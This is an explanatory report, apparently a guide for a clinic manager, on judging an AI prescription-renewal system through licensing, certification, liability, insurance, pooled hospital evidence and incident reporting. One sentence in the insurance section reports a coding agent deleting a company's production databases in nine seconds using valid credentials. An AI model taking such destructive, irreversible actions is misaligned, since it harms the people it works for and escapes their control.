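Bressman and colleagues think product approval is a poor fit for general-purpose clinical AI. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A chatbot that interprets test results, suggests doses and answers patients' questions has no single task to test. One company may also build the underlying model, another train it further and a third supply add-ons, so it is unclear which company should answer to the regulator.

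Penn LDI proposes licences that would each name the functions a system may perform. Ideally, a new federal board would oversee them. The FDA could keep testing products before they reach the market, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle complaints. Regulators could put a system on probation, order a repair or revoke its licence. They would also publish a database of disciplined systems, so that a manager could learn about failures at other hospitals.

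Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter support the idea, according to Penn LDI, especially for AI that sets its own goals and carries out tasks without supervision. An editorial published with the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a "clever thought experiment" but expects difficulty deciding who is responsible for a system and finding regulators with enough expertise.

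Examiners would also need many test cases, because they would have to test each function separately. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 cases on each of 40 functions, they would need 299 cases without a failure for every function, or almost 12,000 in all. Software can take such an examination overnight, but clinicians have to write the questions and mark the answers. The yearly retest would need new questions too, in case developers had trained their systems on the old ones.

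Licensing would still be better than a general claim that a product is safe for clinical use, because a licence for renewing prescriptions would not also permit dose changes. It would also be stricter than Utah's waiver of its licensing rules, which Bressman (2026) calls a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

### When a certificate is a bad sign

A certificate can make a product look safer than average when it is less safe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. For about half a million popular sites, he compared the lists of certified ones with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads to see what happened.

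Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Certification can suffer from what economists call adverse selection. A dishonest company may have more to gain from a certificate than an honest one, because people would otherwise avoid doing business with it. If the checks are weak, the dishonest company will get through. Edelman found that TRUSTe, which certified websites, relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves and on complaints from users. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. By one count, it had revoked two certificates in ten years.

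Edelman tests certificates the way Goldman tested second opinions, by asking whether trustworthy applicants are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy applicants are. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal therefore multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by 0.45, so visitors should have trusted a site less for having it.

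The IDx-DR trial was much better at separating good systems from bad. Its designers chose the number of patients so that a system with 85% sensitivity would have at least an 85% chance of passing the sensitivity test, and one with 75% would have no more than a 2.5% chance. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a system has 85% sensitivity rather than 75% by at least 34. A buyer can ask any certifier how likely a bad system would have been to fail, and a certificate deserves little weight if the certifier can't answer.

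TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Its rules were also mostly about privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and unwanted software. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Both sides may be right, since one certified site's privacy policy allowed it to share email addresses, and a single registration there led to 485 emails a week. The clinic's manager would make the same mistake as those visitors if he took a data security certificate as evidence of safe prescribing.

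Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified as of January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006 were. (He judged the early members by their later conduct, so the trend is approximate.) He argues that well-behaved early members gave the seal a good name, and worse companies then profited from it because users were slow to notice. Buyers of AI systems should therefore be wary of judging a new certificate by the well-known companies that got it first.

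A stricter certifier, BBBOnLine, did better, though the evidence is thin. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 (1%) of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy. If its sites had been no better than the rest, there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding so few. The advantage disappeared among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

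### Who pays the certifier

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for certification. Edelman (2006) points out that a certifier has little reason to write tough rules if it is paid only when it grants a certificate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers similarly paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and Zeltser thinks AI certification could repeat the problem.

AIUC has several interests in the outcome of certification. It writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, tests them, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors. It also sells insurance that depends on certification. Its founders say this gives it a reason to be strict, since it would lose money by insuring bad agents. The company under review picks its own auditor. One auditor, Schellman, says it assesses companies but does not advise them. That removes one conflict of interest, but Schellman still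 competes for customers who want to pass.

A test can still be useful when the developer pays for it. IDx paid for its own trial, but it had no access to the software or the results during the trial, the image readers did not know what the software had found, and the FDA made the final decision. These arrangements limited the influence of IDx's money but did not eliminate it, because the researchers still designed the study for their sponsor, with advice from the FDA.

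Edelman proposes that certifiers should be liable when they carelessly certify a bad applicant, and that regulators should either make certifiers publish complaints or collect complaints directly. He also considers government licensing of certifiers. Publishing complaints is the cheapest of these measures, and it would have exposed TRUSTe's record early. But it works only if the people harmed know that something went wrong, and a patient whose blood pressure slowly rises after a bad prescription renewal may never complain.

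On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws to regulate the people and organisations that check AI. SB 813 sets rules for organisations that independently assess AI safety risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first framework in the country for such assessments. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity (MLex, 2026).

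The register's reach depends on other laws. The 2025 version of the California State Assembly's *AB 1405* defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute already required. An audit that a company buys voluntarily to certify its prescription software might fall outside that definition. Before the bill became law, AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarised it as banning conflicts of interest and letting people report misconduct by auditors. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex, expects more audit requirements to follow and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

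### Questions to ask about any certificate

The manager should ask the supplier for the certifier's full report as well as the certificate, and look in it for answers to these questions:

- Which version did the certifier test? Zeltser advises buyers to check the agent, model version, tools and flows of data. If the report names only "the agent", the manager can't tell whether it covers what his clinic uses.
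- Under what conditions? A test on healthy adults at one hospital would leave out the patients he is most worried about. He should also look for people whom the certifier excluded and cases in which the system gave no answer.
- What were the tests, and how often would a bad system have passed? He needs the number of cases, the definition of a failure, the pass mark and the date on which the certifier set it. He should also ask how many earlier attempts failed.
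- Who paid, and what could they influence? The supplier may have chosen the auditor, the test cases or the products to submit. It helps if the certifier publishes its refusals.
- What ends it? The report should give an expiry date and list the changes or failures that would suspend the certificate. For AIUC-1, Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The manager should also have the supplier agree in writing to tell him if the certifier withdraws it.

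## Liability and insurance

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's system charges $4 a decision and promises $10,000 to any patient who receives a dangerous renewal. The money would help the patient, and the risk of paying it would give the supplier a reason to prevent failures. The promise may also signal how often the supplier privately expects the system to fail.

### What a promise to pay reveals

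The supplier earns $4 per decision and pays out $10,000 per failure, so before other costs it breaks even at one failure in 2,500 decisions. The pharmacist's 250 clean reviews don't show that the system is that reliable, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%, or about one in 84. At that rate, the supplier would pay out about $120 for every $4 it earned. To show by review alone that the system fails no more often than the break-even rate, the pharmacist would need about 7,500 clean cases, which would take her two years.

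A supplier's promise to pay $10,000 for each failure is evidence of reliability because it costs a bad supplier more than a good one. A supplier whose system fails once in 10,000 decisions expects to pay $1 per decision, while one whose system fails once in 500 expects to pay $20. Both could call their products safe, but only the first could keep this promise and stay in business. A weak certificate doesn't provide the same evidence, because good and bad suppliers can buy it for the same price.

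The signal is only as reliable as the supplier's knowledge of its own failure rate. A young company that has checked 500 decisions and found no failures may sincerely make the promise and still be wrong about its failure rate. The manager should ask how many decisions the supplier has checked and how it checked them.

The supplier must also be able to pay. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank can pay for 20 failures. After that it is bankrupt, and further failures cost its owners nothing. Such a company might make a promise it can't keep, especially if the promise wins customers. Insurance, or money held in a separate account, would make the promise more credible.

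Finally, the supplier has to face claims when the system fails. A patient who never learns that a renewal was wrong will not claim $10,000. The table shows how often a system with a $4 fee could fail before its supplier lost money. The $200 rows use the usual liability cap in Doctronic's terms of service.

| Payment per claim | Failures that lead to a claim | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
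| $10,000 | All | 1 in 2,500 |
| $10,000 | One in ten | 1 in 250 |
| $200 | All | 1 in 50 |
| $200 | One in ten | 1 in 5 |

The manager could tie payment to audits instead of complaints. If the pharmacist reads a random tenth of the decisions and the supplier pays $100,000 for each dangerous renewal she finds, the supplier again expects to lose $10,000 per dangerous renewal. The contract would have to define a dangerous renewal and name someone to settle disputes.

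### A reason to take care

Suppose an extra check on each patient's kidney results would cost the supplier 50 cents a decision and prevent one dangerous renewal in every 10,000 decisions. If each such failure costs the supplier $10,000, the check saves an average of $1 a decision and is worth adding. At $200 a failure, it saves only two cents, and a supplier that cares only about money will leave it out.

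The American Medical Association wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under its policy, reproduced in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry suitable insurance and reflect this in their agreements with users.

Liability can also give a supplier a reason to hide faults. The AMA therefore opposes payment for systems sold under "gag clauses", which forbid customers from discussing flaws or injuries. A clinic might become careless about sending complete files if the supplier paid for every mistake, so a sensible supplier will attach conditions to its promise to pay.

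### Who is responsible now

Under US malpractice law, doctors are usually the first held responsible for a medical error, whether or not they used AI, although hospitals can also be liable (AJMC, 2026). Courts have decided few relevant cases. Stanford HAI (2024) describes an analysis of 51 cases in which AI or other software was involved in a physical injury. They mostly concerned defects in software for managing care, doctors' use of software in their decisions, and malfunctions in medical devices.

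In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) discuss eight situations distinguished by legal scholars, who expected a doctor to risk liability in only two. In one, an AI system correctly recommends standard care, the doctor rejects the advice and the patient suffers. In the other, the system wrongly recommends non-standard care and the doctor follows it. Even then, mock jurors often did not blame the doctor.

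If real courts follow this pattern, a reviewer is legally safest when she agrees with the system. That makes agreement between doctors and AI, such as the 91% reported in Utah, weaker evidence that the AI was right. Saenz and colleagues caution that only lawsuits will settle these questions.

A patient can also sue the developer for carelessness, for example if it tested the system on the same data it had used for training. The hospital can sue for breach of contract if the system does not meet the agreed specifications.

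Michael Froomkin, a law professor, told Chief Healthcare Executive that if no human is in the loop, it is "not controversial" that the tool's designer is liable. In *Malfunction, Malpractice?*, a podcast from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, law professor Nic Terry says he expects institutions to bear more liability too, because they buy the machines, install them and train staff to use them. If they are right, ending the pharmacist's reviews would move responsibility from her towards the supplier and the clinic.

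### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law is about to become more favourable to people injured by software. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and software as a service, as a product (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

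Suppose a bad renewal damages the kidneys of a patient in Germany. She does not have to prove that the supplier was careless, but she does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. The new rules help her do this:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the supplier must disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as logs. The court can order the supplier to present it in an understandable form and can protect trade secrets.
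2. If the supplier doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

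The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. But a clinic that substantially modifies an AI system without the original manufacturer's involvement, perhaps by retraining it, can count as its manufacturer.

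The patient may still lose, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and one failure in 10,000 decisions might not make it defective. She could collect on a promise of $10,000 per failure without having to prove a defect. The supplier also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the supplier's control. Courts will have to decide how that defence applies to language models, whose makers know that the models fail but often can't predict when.

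The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the money lost when a software agent buys the wrong airline tickets.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's or user's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims still depend largely on each country's law.

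### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict about automated driving concerns a system that the driver was supposed to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

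In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a crash involving a Model S. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to an Electrek report republished by the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 November 2026, the appeal was still pending, and Tesla was arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

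In September, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If McGee was misled, the crash was partly a result of overtrust.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If only the $43 million counts as compensation, the limit would be about $129 million. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to invent safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar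 Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, and one verdict can't show which is larger. Most of the award is punitive, so much of its deterrent effect depends on the damages that the attorneys general want to limit.

### Firms that accepted liability

Some companies have accepted liability without waiting for a court to assign it. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye exam that began as IDx-DR, states in a brochure that it assumes liability for the performance of its algorithms. Mercedes-Benz said it would take legal responsibility for crashes while its Drive Pilot system was driving, as *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars* reports. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, so the driver may read a book while the car drives itself, but only in certain conditions.

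| | Digital Diagnostics | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm accepted | Liability for the accuracy of its eye exam | Legal responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot is driving |
| Where that applies | Clinics that use the exam as its label directs | Specific conditions, such as slow motorway traffic |
| What it leaves to others | Misuse, and a doctor's decision to override the result | Driving at all other times |

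Michael Abràmoff, the founder of Digital Diagnostics, explains the limits of the company's liability in the Petrie-Flom Center's podcast. He compares the company to a doctor who is responsible for her own decisions, and says it has no control over a physician who ignores a positive result. According to the review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, he and his colleagues would leave liability with the clinician when AI only assists.

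It is less clear what the company would owe a patient whose disease the software missed. The FDA authorised the software on the evidence of its main trial, in which it missed about one diseased patient in eight, so a miss could be within the specification the company promised to meet. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, note that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital. A buyer should therefore read the contract rather than rely on the brochure.

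Mercedes began selling Level 3 cars in Germany in May 2022, and Fortune (2024) reported that Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year in the US. The company has since paused the programme because of rising costs, limited usefulness and supplier changes, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It is promoting a "Level 2++" system instead. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour.

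Liability helps explain both the narrow limits and the retreat. Executives worried about it before Drive Pilot went on sale, and Fortune (2021) reported that many preferred to keep improving driver assistance. According to S&P Global (2026), the Mercedes and BMW Level 3 systems are tightly limited because manufacturers assume liability when the systems are active. Advanced Level 2 systems leave responsibility with the driver, and companies can introduce them much more widely.

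A company that accepts liability for its driving software in slow traffic but not at high speed has shown where it is confident enough to risk its money. But a company can also avoid that risk by keeping a person nominally in charge, even if the software does nearly all the driving.

### How an insurer prices a system with few past claims

Car insurers set premiums from millions of past claims. Insurers have almost no claims for a new AI system, so they have to estimate its failure rate another way. Many test the system on simulated cases, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers can multiply the estimated failure rate by the expected payment per failure, then add their costs and a margin for error. They can also cap the total they will pay, exclude some uses and change the price as claims arrive.

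The clinic handles 3,600 requests a year. An insurer that paid $10,000 per failure and assumed the highest failure rate compatible with 250 clean reviews would allow for about 43 failures a year and charge about $430,000. The supplier's fees from the clinic come to $14,400. If the system then handled 30,000 old requests without a dangerous renewal, the same method would give a premium of about $3,600. A real insurer would probably start from its best estimate rather than the upper limit, but better evidence would still make cover much cheaper.

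The manager can also use the premium to judge the system's risk. If an insurer charges $2 a decision for $10,000 of cover, it presumably expects fewer than one paid claim in 5,000 decisions. Unlike most certifiers, the insurer loses money if it is too optimistic. But it is estimating claims, so a system whose failures go unnoticed could be cheap to insure.

Failures that happen together are the hardest to price. Suppose 1,000 clinics like this one use the same system, which normally fails once in 10,000 decisions. An insurer would expect to pay $300,000 a month for 30 failures. If a bad update raised the failure rate to 1% everywhere, the insurer would owe $30 million for that month. Insuring more clinics does not spread this risk, because they all run the same software.

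Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. The danger he described is that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, as aicentral reports in *The coverage gap*.

### New cover and new exclusions

Insurers are selling more AI cover in some policies while removing it from others. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that large insurers were asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American made such requests, according to aicentral. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

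In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, issued exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three. The first removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies. The second removes cover only for advertising and similar personal claims. The third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work.

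The exclusions are optional, and many traditional policies still cover losses from AI, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). Much of this cover is "silent", meaning the policy does not mention AI. National Law Review's *Client Alert* warns that a business may lose this cover at its next policy renewal without noticing. The manager should ask his insurers in writing whether the clinic's policies, including its malpractice policy, cover a prescription renewal that no person approved.

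Cyber insurers have moved the other way and added AI to their policies, though the limits can be low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind, but this agent used valid credentials, so such a policy might not pay. An organisation that gives its agents more freedom may therefore have less cover for what they do.

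Dedicated policies fill some of the gap. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose AIUC-1 standard is linked to its insurance, has backing from the Lloyd's of London market, and the British start-up Testudo also sells AI cover. Testudo's chief executive says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

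### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it owns, and compensation can't bring back people who have died. Specialist insurers told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra, so liability gives them little reason to prevent it.

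Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses. For larger ones, some people in the industry want the US government to provide a backstop. Others propose a shared fund like the one that vaccine manufacturers pay into, which compensates patients without requiring them to prove fault. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* suggests a pool financed by AI companies, with fixed payments for different degrees of harm. The EU Directive also allows national schemes to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent.

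These funds compensate victims well, but they weaken the incentive and the signal. If every company pays the same amount into a pool, a careless one passes most of the cost of its failures to its competitors. Contributions that rise with each company's failures would reduce the problem. For a system that could kill hundreds of people at once, regulators need to require strong evidence of safety before anyone uses it, whatever the company promises to pay.

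### Causation too hard to prove

Stanford HAI warns that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to hold developers liable under traditional product rules. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* discusses one response, which is to presume that the manufacturer is responsible unless it can show otherwise. The EU partly does this through its disclosure rules and presumptions.

Even complete logs may not show what caused an injury. Suppose a dangerous renewal raises a patient's chance of a stroke that year from 2% to 3%. Among patients like her, the system causes one stroke in every three, and nobody can tell which one. A court that requires proof that the system more likely than not caused the stroke would reject all three claims. The EU presumption for typical injuries might help these patients, but the supplier could try to rebut it with the same figures. A fixed payment for each dangerous renewal avoids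 this problem because it is owed whether or not the patient is injured.

### Contract terms that remove remedies

A supplier can advertise its confidence and then use its contract to avoid paying. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance, but its user terms denied liability for malpractice. The EU Directive bars suppliers from using a contract to limit their liability to injured people. That protection does not cover a clinic's own claims against its supplier, so the clinic has to negotiate those terms. In the United States, the manager should look for liability caps, compulsory arbitration and clauses that make the clinic repay the supplier's losses. If the supplier refuses to remove a low cap, he should treat its promise as worth no more than the cap.

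### Blame that falls on the nearest human

Froomkin calls the person who works alongside an AI system the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The developer can say that its product only gave advice and a person made the decision. Under the US learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to patients by adequately warning the professional who uses its product. Brookings, a think tank, argues that blaming only the doctor would let developers "rest on their laurels".

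The 2026 review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* finds that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible when AI assists with a decision. It adds that doctors may eventually face claims for ignoring an accurate system as well as for following a faulty one.

A developer can be liable even when someone else is also at fault. The jury in the Tesla case held the company partly responsible even though McGee had taken his eyes off the road. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when someone else, such as a pharmacist, also contributed to the harm.

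The clinic's pharmacist is exposed in this way if she has to approve renewals faster than she can read them. She approved 50 of the first 300 without reading them, and if one of those had harmed a patient, the record would have shown that she approved it. The manager should either give her enough time to judge each request or stop recording her approval as a check. Before he stops recording it, he should get the supplier to accept liability in writing.

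## Learning from other users, professionals and systems

The clinic's manager has 250 clean cases, but others may have evidence about the system that he lacks. Peer evidence comes from other adopters, professionals who judge the same cases, or comparable AI systems. Its value depends mainly on whether these sources would make the same mistakes or miss the same failures.

### Pooling records from twenty hospitals

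Suppose twenty hospitals use the system, and each has checked 250 renewals without finding a failure. Together they have 5,000 clean cases. If those cases were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/5,000, or 0.06%, compared with 1.2% for the clinic alone.

But cases from one hospital have things in common, such as the way staff fill in patients' files. A system that misreads one hospital's files may fail there repeatedly and nowhere else. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of cases, which is how many independent cases would carry about the same information:

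effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number from each hospital, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases at the same hospital. If ρ is 0, every case counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the cases at a hospital have the same outcome, so 5,000 cases from 20 hospitals give only as much evidence as 20 independent cases. If ρ is 0.02, they give as much evidence as 5,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.02), or about 840, independent cases.

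| Correlation within a hospital | Effective number of cases | Rough upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.005 | 2,230 | 0.13% |
| 0.02 | 840 | 0.36% |
| 0.1 | 190 | 1.6% |

A correlation as small as 0.02 matters when failures are rare. If the system fails on 1 request in 1,000 overall, a correlation of 0.02 means that after one failure at a hospital, another request there has about a 2% chance of failing.

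The hospitals can't work out the correlation from their own results, because they would need to see whether failures cluster in a few places, and they have had no failures. So the manager has to assume a value, perhaps based on similar software that has failed, and check whether he would make the same decision if the true value were higher.

Adding hospitals helps more than adding cases at each one. With a correlation of 0.02, a single hospital can never contribute more than 50 effective cases, and its first 250 cases provide 42. A hundred hospitals with 50 cases each also have 5,000 cases, but these provide about 2,500 effective cases, and the upper limit is 0.12%.

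The pooled limit applies to the average of hospitals like these, so the system could still do badly at one hospital or clinic. Pooling also requires that the hospitals use the same version of the system and the same definition of failure. The manager should also ask whether the records leave out hospitals that stopped using the system. If 25 hospitals tried it and five gave it up after bad renewals, a supplier's list of current customers would show only the other twenty, all with clean records.

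### When adopters copy each other

Twenty users may adopt a system on the evidence of far fewer than twenty trials. Suppose hospitals with no prior opinion decide one after another whether to buy a system. Each runs a short trial that gives the right verdict 70% of the time, and can see what earlier hospitals decided but not their trial results. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if its own trial went badly, because two good trials outweigh one bad one. The fourth is in the same position, since the third would have bought whatever its trial showed and its decision therefore adds no evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

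A bad system has a 9% chance of passing the first two trials. If those two hospitals disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two start afresh, so the total chance that everyone comes to accept a bad system is about 16%. If twenty hospitals shared their trial results instead, the chance that a bad system passed most of the trials would be under 2%.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers had published their tests, so its popularity was weak evidence that it worked. The manager should ask other clinics what they found when they checked the system, and give little weight to how many customers it has.

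### Reporting failures so that others can learn

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. As NASA (2021) recounts, a United crew had the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

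NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report incidents to NASA instead of to the FAA, which regulates them. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and may phone the sender. Staff then remove all names and destroy the original report.

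The FAA will not fine or suspend people over a violation they report to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was their first in five years. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The clinic depends on this kind of openness too. The manager knows about the 50 unread approvals only because the pharmacist admitted them. If he punished her, the next pharmacist would probably keep quiet and leave him with a record that looked better than it was. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews by Kioulepoglou and colleagues in which pilots working in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage suppresses reports.

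Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard, but they can't show how common it is. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA says its reports can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Gao and colleagues, cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, found that accidents help predict later voluntary reporting. A jump in reports may therefore mean that people are more worried, even if flying is no more dangerous.

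The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes of automated cars if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For cars that drive themselves, these include crashes that injure someone or cause property damage above a set amount. The threshold is higher for cars with only driver assistance.

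The order gives companies common definitions, but it doesn't require them to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a better record than one with five crashes in 1 million miles, even though it had more crashes. Companies with better recording equipment may also report more crashes because they learn of more. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential three details that anyone trying to apply the evidence to another car would need: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions.

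Since June 2025, companies have no longer had to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, as NHTSA explained in a May 2026 notice. This saves paperwork, but a missing report can now mean that there were no crashes or that the company failed to report one. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new rules do not meaningfully address underreporting.

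Aviation also inspired the AI Incident Database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), but its entries come mainly from news and trade media. Journalists will rarely hear about a bad prescription renewal that a pharmacist caught in time. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. Without a count of uses, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's products fail more often or have more users.

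| | Aviation's ASRS | US automated-vehicle reports | AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other staff, voluntarily | Named companies, by order | Volunteers, mostly from news stories |
| What they report | Unsafe events and hazards | Crashes above set thresholds | Incidents, under definitions that vary by database |
| Count of uses | No | No | No |
| Protection | Anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties | Companies can request confidentiality for some details | Less relevant, since most reports are already public |

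Legal duties may lead to better data on AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes that each report also explain how an agent failed, information that general databases record only partly or not at all.

The twenty hospitals could do better than all three systems at modest cost. Each month, every hospital would report the software version, the number of decisions, how many someone checked, and the number of failures under a shared definition, even if that number was zero. Staff could also confidentially report failures that their managers might prefer to leave out.

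### Asking professionals to judge the same cases

A pharmacist who sees that the system has approved a renewal may read the file less critically. Blind review avoids this:

1. The manager draws a random sample of requests and adds some that he knows the system ought to refuse.
2. Two pharmacists judge each request against a standard fixed in advance, without seeing the system's decision or each other's.
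3. If they disagree, a third pharmacist decides, also without seeing the system's decision.
4. Only then does someone compare their judgements with what the system did.

Utah's volunteer reviewers could provide strong evidence if they worked this way.

The manager can also measure how much the system influences its reviewers by showing them its recommendation for a random half of requests. Suppose reviewers approve 98% of 250 renewals when they see a recommendation to renew, and 93% of another 250 when it is hidden. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so he could conclude that some of the agreement came from seeing the recommendation.

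Two blind reviewers can still make the same error, for example if the file they both read leaves out a drug. It helps if at least one reviewer has the patient's full record or works somewhere else, where staff have learned to worry about different things.

### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

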